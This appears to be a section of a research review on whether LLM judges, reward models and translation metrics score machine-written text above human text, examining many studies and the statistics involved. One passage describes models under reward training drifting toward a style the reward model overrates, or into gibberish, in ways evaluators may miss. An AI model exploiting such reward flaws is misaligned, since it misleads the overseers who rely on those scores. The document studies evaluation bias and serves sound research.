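In the running example, the judge scored machine-written texts 1.2 points higher than human-written ones, while the panel scored them 0.3 points higher. Several research teams have made the same comparison with real texts, hiding the source from both the LLM judges and the human readers. The judges usually favoured machine text more than people did. How strongly these results indicate bias depends on whether anyone established how good the texts were.

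### Judges against blind human readers

Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2025) report the best-known result in *AI–AI bias*. They collected 109 product listings, 100 abstracts of scientific papers and 250 film plot summaries, all written by people, and had language models write competing versions. They then showed LLMs the two versions side by side and asked them to recommend one of the products, papers or films. Research assistants did the same task without knowing who had written what. The table shows how often each group picked the item with the machine-written text.

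| Item | GPT-4's text: people | GPT-4's text: LLMs | GPT-3.5's text: people | GPT-3.5's text: LLMs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Products | 36% | 89% | 29% | 66% |
| Papers | 61% | 78% | 49% | 60% |
| Films | 58% | 70% | 57% | 56% |

The human sample in this comparison is small, with 13 assistants in total and six for each kind of item. An earlier version, *AI AI Bias* (Laurito, Davis and colleagues, 2024), lists 214 human choices involving GPT-4's product descriptions. If six people made those choices and a tenth of the variation lay between people, the choices carry about as much information as 48 independent ones, and the margin of error is about 14 percentage points. The 53-point difference for products is well outside that margin, the 17-point difference for papers is barely outside it, and the 12-point difference for films is within it. The 2024 version called the result for papers inconclusive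 because the models might simply have written better abstracts.

Both product descriptions in each comparison were of the same product, so better writing was a poor reason for LLM judges to recommend the one with the machine-written text. Yu (2025), in *Addressing the broader implications of AI–AI bias in decision-making systems*, objects that because the texts were unlabelled, the preference may not come from recognising AI authorship. This is a fair objection to calling the preference discrimination by identity, but a preference for machine-like prose would have the same effect on human sellers. Kulveit, Laurito and colleagues (2025), in *Reply to Yu et al*, point out that professionals often write product listings and that researchers put a lot of effort into their abstracts, so the human texts were not obviously weak.

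The percentages may understate the preference, because some models tended to pick whichever item came first. Showing each pair in both orders stops this from favouring either source, but the choices based on position still pull the result towards 50 per cent. If a model picks the first item regardless of content in 80 per cent of comparisons, and picks the machine-written item in 90 per cent of the rest, it will choose machine text only 58 per cent of the time overall.

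*The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (Tutone, Franceschelli and Musolesi, 2026) compared 100 short stories from a Reddit writing forum with 100 by five recent models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. A group of 115 people and one LLM judge, Llama 3.3 70B, rated the stories from 1 to 5 on 11 qualities. The judge rated each quality in a separate call.

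| Quality | People: human, machine | Gap | Judge: human, machine | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 3.03, 3.18 | 0.15 | 4.20, 4.90 | 0.70 |
| Fluency | 3.44, 3.63 | 0.19 | 4.43, 5.00 | 0.57 |
| Elaboration | 3.17, 3.54 | 0.37 | 4.86, 5.00 | 0.14 |
| Surprise | 3.20, 3.07 | −0.13 | 4.77, 4.90 | 0.13 |
| Overall creativity | 3.16, 3.27 | 0.11 | 4.90, 5.00 | 0.10 |
| Average of all 11 | | 0.14 | | 0.40 |

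People rated the human and machine stories about equally, with significant differences only in authenticity and elaboration, both in favour of the machine stories. The LLM judge rated the machine stories significantly higher on all 11 qualities, which Tutone and colleagues take as evidence of a strong bias.

Their evidence is weaker than it sounds, because a significant gap for the judge and a non-significant one for people do not show that the two gaps differ. For overall creativity, the gaps are almost the same size, and the judge's is significant only because its scores hardly vary. A rough calculation from the published standard errors puts the judge's gap clearly above the human one on novelty, flexibility, fluency and authenticity. The judge also gave every machine story a 5 on six of the 11 qualities, so it could not show a larger preference on those.

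Quality was only loosely controlled in this study, because each story had about 2.2 human ratings and the people and the models wrote from different prompts. Nine in ten raters were native Italian speakers, and the stories were available in Italian. Gemini translated the human stories and each model translated its own, so anyone who read in Italian was reading machine prose even when a person had written the story. If the judge read the English originals, it could have responded to differences in style that many raters never saw. A preference for machine style is still the most likely explanation for the four larger gaps, but the other seven need no special explanation.

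### Literature reviews and a reversed ranking

The sharpest disagreement between people and a judge is over literature reviews. Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *LitReview Arena*, recruited 105 researchers to compare anonymous drafts on topics they knew. Each comparison showed two drafts from a pool of ten sources: people and nine AI systems. The researchers chose the better draft on coverage, support for claims, structure, suggestions for research and overall usefulness. Zhao and colleagues collected about 3,000 such judgments and turned them into Elo ratings, which come from chess. The ratings R_A and R_B predict how often A will beat B:

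1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400)).

Based on the experts' verdicts on overall usefulness, the human drafts had a rating of 1,669 and the best AI system, GPT-5.2, had 1,449. With that gap, a human draft should beat one by GPT-5.2 about 78 per cent of the time. Zhao and colleagues then had Qwen3 235B judge 500 of the comparisons. Based on its verdicts, the human drafts had a rating of 310 and GPT-5.2 had 2,490.

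Five hundred comparisons are too few to establish the win rate that those ratings imply for human drafts, about 1 in 280,000. Ratings become this extreme when one side almost never wins. The order of the ten sources is more informative. The experts ranked the human drafts first, while the judge ranked them eighth, ahead of only GLM 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

The judge ranked the nine AI systems much as the experts did, with a correlation of .97 based on the published ratings. Adding the human drafts lowers the correlation to .64. (Zhao and colleagues report .47, probably because they recalculated the experts' ranking from the 500 comparisons.) Validating this judge only on machine-written reviews would therefore have made it look nearly perfect.

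Stronger judges agreed more closely with the experts, with reported correlations of .77 for GPT-5.4 and .81 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. These correlations don't show that the judges treated the human drafts fairly, because a judge that ranked the nine AI systems exactly as the experts did but put the human drafts sixth would have a correlation of .82.

The correlations rose to .95 and .98 when Zhao and colleagues added examples of expert verdicts and expert-written research suggestions to the prompt. With ten sources, correlations can be that high only if the human drafts rank in the top three. So a better prompt can remove most of the disagreement, at least for judges as capable as these.

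This study controlled for quality better than the story study did. The readers were experts on the topic, could look up the citations, and were told not to rely on fluency. Pairs of experts agreed on overall usefulness 86 per cent of the time. Qwen's judgments are unlikely to have reflected merits in the machine drafts that all these experts missed. However, the experts may have been biased too. Removing names does not remove style, so a researcher tired of machine prose could mark it down without knowing for certain where it came from.

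### Conflicting results on summaries

Fang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Blind to the Human Touch*, had nine small models choose between human and machine summaries of 562 news and how-to articles. They kept the human summaries to between 95 and 105 words, asked the models for 100 words, and showed each pair in both orders. Every judge except the smallest, a one-billion-parameter version of Gemma, preferred the machine summary more often when it shared fewer words and phrases with the human one. The judges rarely chose the human summary at any level of overlap.

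This trend is weak evidence of bias, because any preference will fade as two texts become more alike. If the machine summaries were better, an unbiased judge would also prefer them most clearly when they differed most from the human ones. Fang and colleagues had no human raters, so they did not control for quality and cannot rule out any of the explanations. They do show that length and order are not the cause. The judges also preferred summaries by the one-billion-parameter Gemma, so they were not just favouring their own writing.

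*Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2026) used better judges and a more detailed rubric, and found the opposite. It compared human summaries with those of five leading models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, on material ranging from Chinese fiction to EU law. Crowd workers who did not know which summaries were human ranked the human summary higher in 66 to 90 per cent of comparisons, depending on the model. When the five models judged one another's summaries against the human ones, they ranked the human summary higher in 70 to 95 per cent of comparisons.

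People and judges agreed on the reasons as well. Both scored the human summaries higher for informativeness and faithfulness, and both gave the models more credit for form. On coherence, for example, people put GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 ahead of the human writers by 0.13 to 0.25 points. Here a real difference in quality is the simplest explanation, and there is no sign that the judges favoured machine text. (Their slightly higher percentages do not show a bias towards human text either, since a more consistent evaluator will produce more lopsided results from the same difference in quality.)

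LLM judges do not always prefer machine text. The two studies' results could differ because of the size of the judges, the human summaries, or the instructions. Fang and colleagues asked only for the name of the best summary, whereas Liu and colleagues asked for a ranking and separate scores on informativeness, faithfulness, coherence and conciseness. Trying both prompts on the same judges and summaries would be an easy way to test how much the instructions matter.

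### Research papers and the choice of pairs

*LLM-REVal* (Li, Gu and colleagues, 2025) paired 100 human-written submissions to the ICLR machine-learning conference with 100 papers that DeepSeek models wrote from the same keywords. In the current version of the study, three newer models reviewed all 200 papers, scoring each from 1 to 10.

| Reviewer | Human papers | Machine papers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
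| GPT-5.5 | 5.44 | 5.77 | 0.33 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 5.69 | 5.86 | 0.17 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 5.65 | 5.79 | 0.14 |

The differences are small but matter at the acceptance threshold of 6. Under DeepSeek's and Gemini's scores, 71 per cent of the machine papers would have been accepted, against 49 and 47 per cent of the human papers, respectively. General leniency towards weak papers accounted for much of the apparent favouritism in real conference reviews, but it cannot explain this gap, because it could bring a weak paper's score closer to a strong one's but not above it.

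Li and colleagues tested whether people agreed with the LLM reviews, using the 15 pairs in which those reviews most favoured the machine paper, by about 0.8 points on average. Two annotators judged each pair without knowing the sources. Of their 30 judgements, 17 favoured the human paper, 10 favoured the machine paper, and three were ties.

Selecting the pairs with the largest score gaps makes people and LLMs appear to disagree more than they do, because those gaps are partly due to luck, as top exam marks are. Suppose an unbiased reviewer scores 100 pairs, the two sources are equally good on average, and half the variance in the gaps is noise. The 15 largest gaps in favour of machines would average about 1.55 standard deviations, but the true difference in quality would average only half that. Annotators would therefore seem to favour the machine papers less than the reviewer did. If we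 selected the 15 largest gaps in favour of humans instead, the same annotators would seem to favour the human papers less.

In this example, selection only shrinks the machine papers' lead, whereas Li and colleagues' annotators reversed it. The difference may reflect a real disagreement, but a 17-to-10 split is weak evidence. A fair coin tossed 27 times would split at least that unevenly about a quarter of the time, and the two verdicts on each pair are not independent. Fifteen randomly drawn pairs would have given a fairer estimate, though 15 is still too few.

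Li and colleagues did not control for quality in the other 85 pairs, but the machine papers' findings were worthless, though the papers may well have been better written. Running all the experiments would have cost too much, so the models made up the results, with claimed improvements capped at those in the matching human paper. Neither the LLM reviewers nor the annotators could tell from reading the papers that the results were invented, so both were judging how good the papers looked.

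### Labels shown to the judge

None of these judges saw source labels, so they could respond only to cues in the text, such as vocabulary and structure. Source labels have a separate effect on scores, often in the opposite direction.

Haverals and Martin (2025), in *The human-authorship halo*, measured both influences on the same passages. Raymond Queneau told the same trivial story in 99 styles in his 1947 French book *Exercises in Style*. Haverals and Martin took 30 of these versions in English translation and had GPT-4 write its own version of each. 556 people and 13 LLMs chose which version better matched each style, with no authorship labels, correct labels or swapped ones. The table shows how often they chose GPT-4's version.

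| Labels | People | LLMs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.3% | 49.4% |
| Correct | 47.8% | 29.8% |
| Swapped | 61.5% | 64.1% |

Without authorship labels, LLMs chose GPT-4's and Queneau's passages about equally often, while people chose GPT-4's slightly more often. Swapping the labels shifted people's choices by 13.7 percentage points and the LLMs' by 34.3, both towards the text labelled as human. The passages stayed the same, so their quality cannot explain the shift.

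The labels affected even judgments that anyone could check. One exercise bans the letter "e", but GPT-4's attempt used it nine times. The LLMs chose that attempt 29 per cent of the time when it was labelled correctly, and 64 per cent of the time when it was labelled as a person's work.

Other labels have had smaller or different effects. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) reports that judges gave an average score of about 4.9 to work labelled as their own and 4.5 to work labelled as another's. The true source made almost no difference once the experimenters matched the work on quality.

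*Same Text, Different Filename* (Popov, 2026) tested a subtler label, the filename, on three recent models: GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon. They scored four unpublished texts by Popov from 0 to 10, under filenames such as "Document_from_Sergey" and "Document_from_Claude". Compared with a neutral or human filename, an LLM's name lowered GPT's scores by 0.09 points and Gemini's by 0.20, and raised Claude's by 0.12. In a second experiment, with 90 machine-written texts, all three judges gave scores 0.11 to 0.13 points lower under LLM names than under human ones.

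These averages hide larger effects on individual documents. Claude scored an exam answer 0.75 points higher under its own name than under a rival's, but a book excerpt 0.56 points lower. Only about a fifth of the variation that labels caused in Claude's scores was consistent across documents, compared with about 60 per cent for the other two judges. An average label effect near zero is therefore no assurance for any particular author. (Popov had to send the filename as part of the prompt, and a small test suggested that uploading a real file changes the effect.)

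Popov's shifts look much smaller than Haverals and Martin's, but the two are hard to compare. When two passages are almost equally good, a slight change in preference can flip many choices. A filename is also less conspicuous than an explicit author label.

Researchers comparing sources should remove filenames and other metadata before scoring. Otherwise, a judge's preference for text labeled with a human name may partly cancel its preference for machine prose, so a judge with both biases could appear fair. Cues in the text will remain, and they seem to matter more than the labels. In Popov's second experiment, under neutral filenames, Gemini scored its own family's texts 0.55 points above what their general quality predicted, several times the average effect of any label.

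### Does predictability explain the preference?

One popular explanation is that LLM judges favour text they find predictable. The usual measure is perplexity. For a text of N words or word fragments, it is

exp(−(1/N) × Σ ln P(word | the words before it)),

where P is the probability that the model gives to each word. A perplexity of 10 means that the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it had been choosing among ten equally likely words. Machine text tends to have low perplexity, because models mostly write words that models consider likely.

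The earlier finding that predictability accounts for 61 per cent of judges' preference for their own model family fits this explanation. So do the story ratings, in which the judge's scores fell on all 11 qualities as perplexity rose. But people also gave slightly lower ratings to less predictable stories, so some of the relationship may reflect readability. Among the machine stories alone, the judge's scores rose very slightly with perplexity. The overall pattern could therefore arise just because machine stories are both more predictable and, for whatever reason, higher-scoring. (The judge gave so many of them a 5 that there was little variation left to explain, so this is not strong evidence against the theory either.)

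Other experiments suggest that predictability explains at most part of judges' preferences. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) compares outputs that judges found about equally predictable. Among the most predictable quarter of outputs, judges still favoured their own answers to coding problems, with a ratio of 1.48, where 1 would mean no preference. On health questions the ratio was only 1.03, so predictability could explain nearly all of the preference there. *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) examines a judge's choices between English and Chinese answers. Differences in perplexity correlated with the judge's preferences at only −0.3 to −0.4, which accounts for 9 to 16 per cent of the variation. The judge still leaned towards English when the two answers were equally predictable.

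Neither experiment compares human with machine text. None of the blind studies ran a direct test, which would match human and machine texts on both human ratings and perplexity, then check whether the judge still preferred the machine texts.

### Style, shared training and real quality

The best evidence that surface style affects scores comes from a side experiment by Li and colleagues, who had an LLM rewrite human papers paragraph by paragraph while keeping the content, including the results. Rewriting 40 per cent of a paper raised the average review score from 5.69 to 5.94. This 0.25-point gain is about as large as the gap between machine and human papers in the main study, so wording alone could account for most of it.

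Whether the quarter-point increase is bias depends on whether the rewriting improved the papers. In *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?* (2026), human raters also tended to prefer scientific texts that an LLM had polished, especially for clarity, but preferred the original in a substantial share of cases. No human raters scored Li and colleagues' polished papers. If people would have raised the scores as much, the judges were rewarding better writing.

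Style also includes tone. Li and colleagues compared papers that expose risks or failures with papers that propose new methods, matched by human review score. The LLM reviewers scored the critical papers 0.31 to 0.48 points lower. Human authors who write more critically than models would lose points for their tone, even if the judge ignored who wrote the text.

Shared training could explain why judges from different companies make the same mistakes. Developers train models on similar text and human preferences, so a judge may have learned to reward habits that another model has learned to produce. In the literature reviews, Qwen and DeepSeek agreed with each other on overall usefulness 75 per cent of the time, while Qwen agreed with the experts 61 per cent of the time. On support for claims, the two judges agreed 75 per cent of the time, compared with 56 per cent among the experts. Averaging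 several judges would not remove a preference that they share.

This explanation is compatible with those based on style or predictability, since shared training would give models a common style that would be predictable to all of them. It does not easily explain the results for Liu and colleagues' summaries, where five models from different companies favored the human-written ones. If there is a shared preference, a clear difference in content can outweigh it.

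The remaining possibility, that LLM judges detect real quality that people miss, does little to explain the two clearest cases of disagreement. The product descriptions advertised the same products, and the experts rating literature reviews could follow up the citations, while the judge worked from a short prompt. The explanation is plausible for some other texts, since a model can check a long summary against its source without getting tired, and two volunteers' ratings of a short story don't settle its quality.

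## How reward models and learned metrics score human and machine text

A reward model's scores have an arbitrary zero point, unlike an LLM judge's, because training determines only the differences between scores. Texts that answer different prompts are even harder to compare.

### Why rewards for different prompts share no zero point

For one pair of responses, the quantity that training minimises is

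−log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^−z).

Here x is the prompt, y_w is the response people preferred, y_l is the other one, and r is the reward. Both responses answer the same prompt. If we add some amount f(x) to every reward for that prompt, it appears in both terms and cancels:

[r(x, y_w) + f(x)] − [r(x, y_l) + f(x)] = r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l).

Preference data cannot reveal an amount, f(x), that is added to the reward of every response to a prompt x. This amount can differ from prompt to prompt. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), which introduced a popular way to train language models on preferences without a separate reward model, therefore treats reward functions that differ only by f(x) as equivalent. *Beyond One-Preference-Fits-All Alignment* (2023) restates the result that equivalent reward functions predict the same preferences and lead to the same trained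 model.

In rater-model terms, each prompt is a disconnected subset of the data. A neural network must still output a number, so training produces some offset f(x) for each prompt, much as rater software reports one of infinitely many solutions. This offset may happen to track quality, but nothing in the training requires it to. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) therefore advises against reading a raw reward as an absolute utility.

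The difference between two responses' rewards for the same prompt indicates how often people would prefer one to the other. If the model is well calibrated, a response that scores 1 point higher than another will win 73 per cent of comparisons. Equal rewards mean that people would split evenly, either because the responses are equally good or because opinion is divided. The basic model cannot tell these cases apart because, as *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) notes, it does not allow for ties.

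Suppose people and machines both answer two prompts, but in different proportions. (The figures are invented.)

| Prompt | Human-written texts | Machine-written texts |
|---|---|---|
| Write a birthday poem | 20 texts, mean reward 6.0 | 80 texts, mean reward 5.0 |
| Explain a court ruling | 80 texts, mean reward 1.0 | 20 texts, mean reward 0.0 |
| Both prompts pooled | 2.0 | 4.0 |

The human-written texts score 1 point higher on each prompt, but the machine-written texts have a pooled average 2 points higher. Subtracting 5 from every reward for the poem leaves the reward model's predictions about preferences unchanged, but it changes the pooled averages to 1.0 for human text and 0.0 for machine text. The pooled ranking therefore depends on a constant that the training data did not determine.

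To avoid this, we can take the difference between the sources on each prompt and then average the differences. Pooling is also safe if both sources answer every prompt in the same proportions. But neither method gives a single table for converting rewards into panel scores, because a reward of 5.0 is below average for the poems above and far above average for the explanations. To set each prompt's zero point, we would need a panel score for at least one response to that prompt.

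### Rewards as a detector of machine text

Several researchers have scored human and machine text with reward models to detect which is machine-written. They report AUROC, the chance that a random machine-written text scores higher than a random human-written one. A value of 50 per cent means the scores do not separate the two sources.

Lee, Tack and Shin (2024), in *ReMoDetect*, used the scores of a small reward model from OpenAssistant, an open-source project, to separate machine text from human text. Without further training, the model reached 92.8 per cent on short stories by GPT-4. That result made the finding well known, but the averages over stories, news and biomedical answers were lower, at 79.0 per cent for GPT-4, 80.9 for Llama 3 70B and 64.1 for Gemini Pro. The separation was weakest on the biomedical answers, where experts had written the human text. Three other reward models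 also tended to score machine-written stories higher than human ones.

Lee and colleagues' explanation is that language models learn to write whatever earns a high reward. That is plausible, but nobody rated the quality of the texts, so the machine-written ones may have deserved their scores. The human texts may also have been at an unfair disadvantage. Both human examples the researchers print break off mid-sentence, while their machine-written counterparts are complete. The researchers may have cut them only for printing, but *Zero-Shot Detection of LLM-Generated Text via Implicit Reward Model* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports that truncation was common in earlier tests of this kind.

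Liu and colleagues repeated the test on mostly complete texts, using the same OpenAssistant model and two newer models from the GRM family. The table shows the results for text generated by four models from 2023.

| Scoring model | AUROC |
|---|---|
| OpenAssistant reward model | 70.4% |
| The same model after Lee and colleagues' extra training | 90.4% |
| GRM, based on Gemma 2 2B | 50.6% |
| GRM, based on Llama 3.2 3B | 46.2% |

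Not all reward models score machine text higher than human text. The newer models did better in a different test, where the human texts had been run through paraphrasing, polishing or translation software, but still reached only 61 to 64 per cent. These studies did not test how current reward models score text by current language models.

An AUROC near 50 per cent can also hide a consistent preference. Suppose a reward model always scores the machine-written answer 1 point above the human-written answer to the same prompt, but baseline scores vary between prompts with a standard deviation of 5 points. The AUROC across all prompts would be only about 56 per cent. The share of same-prompt pairs in which the machine text scores higher would be 100 per cent, which makes it the better statistic for measuring source bias.

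Liu and colleagues' own detector uses the reward implied by a language model's training. If training has fully maximised some reward while keeping the model close to its starting version, that reward must equal

r(x, y) = β log [π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)] + β log Z(x),

where π is the trained model's probability of writing the response, π_ref is the starting model's, and β sets how closely training holds the two together. The last term is the same for all responses to a prompt, so it is another f(x). They remove it by leaving the prompt empty and dropping the constant.

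For Llama 3.2 1B, this implied reward separated human from machine text with an AUROC of 97.2 per cent. The result shows that training made machine-like text more probable relative to human text. It is weaker evidence that the developers' reward favoured machine text, because the derivation assumes that the model learned perfectly from a single reward. The score is also a sum over all the words, so it changes with length.

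### Style features that reward models overvalue

Reward models may favour machine text indirectly, through features that are common in it. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) tested five such features: length, list-like structure, jargon, sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user) and vagueness. For each feature, they had GPT-4o rewrite answers to 100 questions to exaggerate the feature, then rewrite those versions to remove the exaggeration. They compared the two sets of rewrites so that any side effects of rewriting would be present in both.

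Three people, four reward models and three LLM judges evaluated each pair. Averaged over the features, the models' preferences conflicted with the human majority's in 39.4 per cent of cases, compared with about half for random choices. Noise in the human verdicts must account for some of the conflict, but it does not explain why the models tended to favour the exaggerated versions in these cases. The features correlated slightly negatively with people's preferences (−0.12 on average) and positively with those of a reward model (0.36).

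How often the reward models disagreed with people depended on the feature. On vagueness and jargon, they disagreed more than half the time. Both strongly favoured structured answers and disagreed in only about 15 per cent of those cases, so penalising every list would make the scores less accurate. On sycophancy, the reward models were close to people, but the LLM judges chose the sycophantic answer 75 to 85 per cent of the time, compared with about half the time for people.

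GPT-4o wrote both versions of every answer, so this experiment does not measure source bias directly. To estimate source bias from a style bias, we also need to know how often each source uses the feature. Suppose a list adds an undeserved 0.8 points to the reward, and 60 per cent of machine-written answers contain one, compared with 10 per cent of human-written answers. Lists then give machine text an average advantage of 0.8 × (0.60 − 0.10), or 0.4 points, which corresponds to winning about 60 per cent of comparisons between equally good answers.

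*Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) adds bold text, frequent paragraph breaks and exclamation marks to the stylistic features that reward models may overvalue. *BiasReducer* (2026) includes a test made of real pairs of answers in which people preferred the shorter one, although the other was at least 1.3 times as long and had at least as much formatting. A reward model that relies on length will fail this test, but selecting pairs this way would make even an unbiased reward model look somewhat biased.

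### Paired texts in two varieties of English

*Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) changed the dialect of each text while keeping its content the same. It used grammar and spelling rules to convert 1,843 prompts, each with a better and a worse response, from mainstream American English into African American Language, then ran 17 reward models on both versions.

The 17 reward models picked the better response 4 percentage points less often on average when the text was in African American Language, and the drop was significant for 12 of them. All 17 also gave higher rewards to mainstream English responses than to versions converted into African American Language, even when the prompt was in African American Language. Both responses in that comparison had the same prompt, so arbitrary zero points cannot explain the result.

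The results changed when Mire and colleagues used 2,365 pairs written by people. Six reward models scored the mainstream version significantly higher, nine scored the African American Language version higher, and two showed no clear difference. One possible reason is that the texts were mostly tweets and had no prompts, unlike the data used to train reward models.

Another possibility is that reward models give lower scores to converted text in either dialect. In the first set, software had converted mainstream text into African American Language. In the second, most texts began as African American Language, and people had translated them into mainstream English. Both results would follow if the originals tended to sound more natural than the conversions. Reviewers had rated the naturalness of the spelling rules' output at only 3 out of 5.

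The design would work for human and machine text with two changes. Researchers could have models rewrite human texts and people rewrite machine texts, so that neither source is always the original. They could also have each text rewritten twice, as Bharadwaj and colleagues did. They would need to check accuracy separately, using pairs of human texts and pairs of machine texts for which people's preferences are known. A reward model could favor neither source on average and still judge human texts much less accurately than machine texts.

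Content is easier to hold constant than quality. There is a strong argument that dialect should not affect how helpful an answer is, but a model's rewrite of a clumsy paragraph may actually be better than the original.

### Literary translation

The clearest recent conflict between readers and automatic metrics comes from translated fiction. *AI translation of literary texts is 'fine'* (Ferstler, Podoxin and colleagues, 2026) compared the openings of 15 recent French-, Polish- and Japanese-language novels in their published English translations, about 8,000 words each, with versions produced by GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 working as translator and reviewer. Fifteen keen readers each read both versions of two openings without knowing which was which, and later compared them in passages of about 300 words.

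Readers chose the human translation in 522 of 772 passage comparisons, or 68 per cent. After reading the whole excerpts, they chose it in 19 of 30 cases, a result that could easily be due to chance. They chose the machine translation in between 4 and 88 per cent of the passage comparisons, depending on the novel.

Ferstler and colleagues then scored the passages with three automatic metrics. COMETKiwi and MetricX-QE are models trained on human ratings of translations. LiTransProQA uses an LLM judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro in this study, to answer questions about literary quality.

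| Metric | Human translation | Machine translation | Correlation with readers |
|---|---|---|---|
| LiTransProQA | 0.920 | 0.996 | −0.12 |
| MetricX-QE (lower is better) | 8.66 | 8.35 | −0.08 |
| MetricX-QE, averaged over paragraphs | 5.67 | 5.18 | −0.22 |
| COMETKiwi, averaged over paragraphs | 0.722 | 0.760 | −0.32 |

All the metrics favoured the machine translations, and all the correlations (Kendall's tau, which compares rankings) were negative. A metric that ignored quality would have a correlation near zero. The correlations were probably negative because readers mostly preferred the human translations, while the metrics mostly favoured the machine ones. These correlations don't show how well the metrics rank machine translations against each other, which is how people usually use them.

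LiTransProQA favours the machine translations partly because the system that produced them used a modified version of the metric to review each passage and revised those that fell short. The human translators did not work towards a similar test. This difference cannot explain the results for the other two metrics, because neither was used in the revisions.

The readers could also have been biased toward text they thought was human, but it is more likely that they liked a version first and then assumed a person had written it. In 28 of 30 comparisons, they believed the version they preferred was the human one, yet only 17 of their 30 guesses about authorship were right. If guesses this close to chance had driven their preferences, the preferences would have split almost evenly between human and machine text.

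This is good evidence that the metrics undervalue published literary translations relative to how much readers enjoy them, but it does not carry over to all writing. *Is Human-Like Text Liked by Humans?* (2025), which covers nine languages and nine kinds of text, found that people do not always prefer human-written text, especially when they cannot clearly tell who wrote it. On some tasks, a higher reward for machine text may match what people want.

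### How training data could create a source preference

Developers usually collect preferences by showing people two responses from language models. If every pair is like this, the data leave a second constant undetermined. We could add any amount to the reward of every human-written text without changing the training loss, because the loss includes no human-written text. Adding pairs of two human-written texts would not help, since the amount would cancel when we subtract one reward from the other. Only pairs with one text from each source can determine how the sources compare.

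A reward model gets no label showing whether a person or a machine wrote a text, so it scores human text using what it has learned about style. If people preferred the tidier of two machine-written answers in its training data, the model may give a low score to an untidy human answer with better content. This is an inference, and testing it would require training reward models that differ only in how many human-written texts their training pairs contain, and comparing their scores with blind readers' choices.

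Training pairs can make a reward model prefer text from one source. Lee and colleagues continued training their reward model on human and ChatGPT answers to the same questions, always marking ChatGPT's as the better one. With about 2,200 training examples, the AUROC for detecting GPT-4's text rose from 79.0 to 90.5 per cent, and further refinements raised it to 97.9. *HLPD* (2025) describes the reverse procedure, training a scoring model to favour human originals over machine-revised versions. Both teams chose their labels to build a detector, but a dataset that regularly paired strong models' answers with weaker human ones would create a preference for machine text unintentionally.

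Reward models can exaggerate small imbalances in their training data. Bharadwaj and colleagues examined 2,500 of the pairs used to train their four reward models. When only one of two answers contained jargon, people had chosen it 54.4 per cent of the time, yet jargon was among the features on which the reward models differed most from people. Adding training pairs in which the worse answer had the feature in question reduced disagreement with people by 17 percentage points for jargon and 23 for vagueness. Disagreement rose by 4 to 5 points for structure and sycophancy, which the original models had not overvalued.

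A similar check is possible for source. For pairs with one text from each source, we can fit

log-odds that people prefer the machine text = a + b × (machine reward − human reward).

If a is −0.8, people choose the machine text only 31 per cent of the time when the two rewards are equal, so the reward model overrates machine text by the panel's standard. As with other DIF statistics, noise in the matching variable (here, the rewards) can make a fair reward model look biased.

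### What happens when a model trains on a biased reward

For training, the arbitrary zero points are harmless. The model that maximises the reward while staying close to its starting version gives each response a probability proportional to

π_ref(y | x) × exp(r(x, y) / β),

and adding f(x) multiplies every response to the prompt by the same factor. By the same argument, an equal bonus for all machine-written text would have no effect, because everything the model writes is machine-written. Such a bonus would spoil a comparison with human writers but leave training unchanged.

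The danger in training is a bonus that varies with how machine-like a text is. Suppose a reward model gives a polished style an undeserved 0.5 points, enough to win 62 per cent of comparisons between equally good answers. If 10 per cent of the starting model's answers have this style and β is 0.1, training multiplies the odds of the style by e^(0.5/0.1), or about 148, raising its share from 10 to 94 per cent. Real training usually stops before this point, but the calculation shows that a modest bias in the scores can make a style nearly universal.

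This bonus alone would also raise the model's average reward by 0.42 points. Its lead in reward over human writers would grow, even on the same prompts, although its answers had become no better. Once nearly all its answers shared the style, the two answers in a new preference pair would seldom differ in it, so new pairs would contain little information to correct the bias.

These are predictions from the formula, and the closest experimental evidence involves more obvious failures. *Writing-Zero* (2025) describes training a model to write by maximising the score of a conventional reward model. Early on, some of the model's responses turned into gibberish, and a separate evaluator scored them poorly. A gradual shift towards a style that reward models overrate would be harder to notice than gibberish, because the text would stay readable and an evaluator with similar training data might overrate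 it too. Detecting the shift would take human readers judging blind and some human-written answers to the same prompts.

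## What can serve as the standard of equal quality

One objection applies to every method for showing that an evaluator favours a source:

1. To detect the bias, we need human and machine texts that are equally good.
2. The standard by which we call them equally good is itself a set of scores, from a panel, from other judges or from other criteria in the rubric.
3. If that standard favours one source by a constant amount, its scores look exactly as they would if that source were better by that amount.

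We therefore cannot tell bias from a real difference in quality from scores alone. The third premise is simple algebra, so we can avoid this conclusion only if the second premise does not hold. That requires a standard that either is not a score or has a known bias.

### One judge, one panel and two sources

Let Δ be the true lead of machine-written texts in points, and let B_J and B_P be the extra points that the judge and the panel give to machine text. If both evaluators' scores rise by one point for each point of quality, the gaps in the running example are

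Δ + B_J = 1.2 for the judge, and
Δ + B_P = 0.3 for the panel.

The two equations have three unknowns, so the scores determine only the difference B_J − B_P = 0.9, which comes from subtracting the second equation from the first. Every row below fits the scores exactly.

| True lead of machine text | Judge's bias | Panel's bias |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 0 | −0.9 |
| 0.3 | 0.9 | 0 |
| 0 | 1.2 | 0.3 |
| −0.3 | 1.5 | 0.6 |

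Scoring more texts would measure the two gaps more precisely but would not rule out any row. A third evaluator would add an equation, but also another unknown bias.

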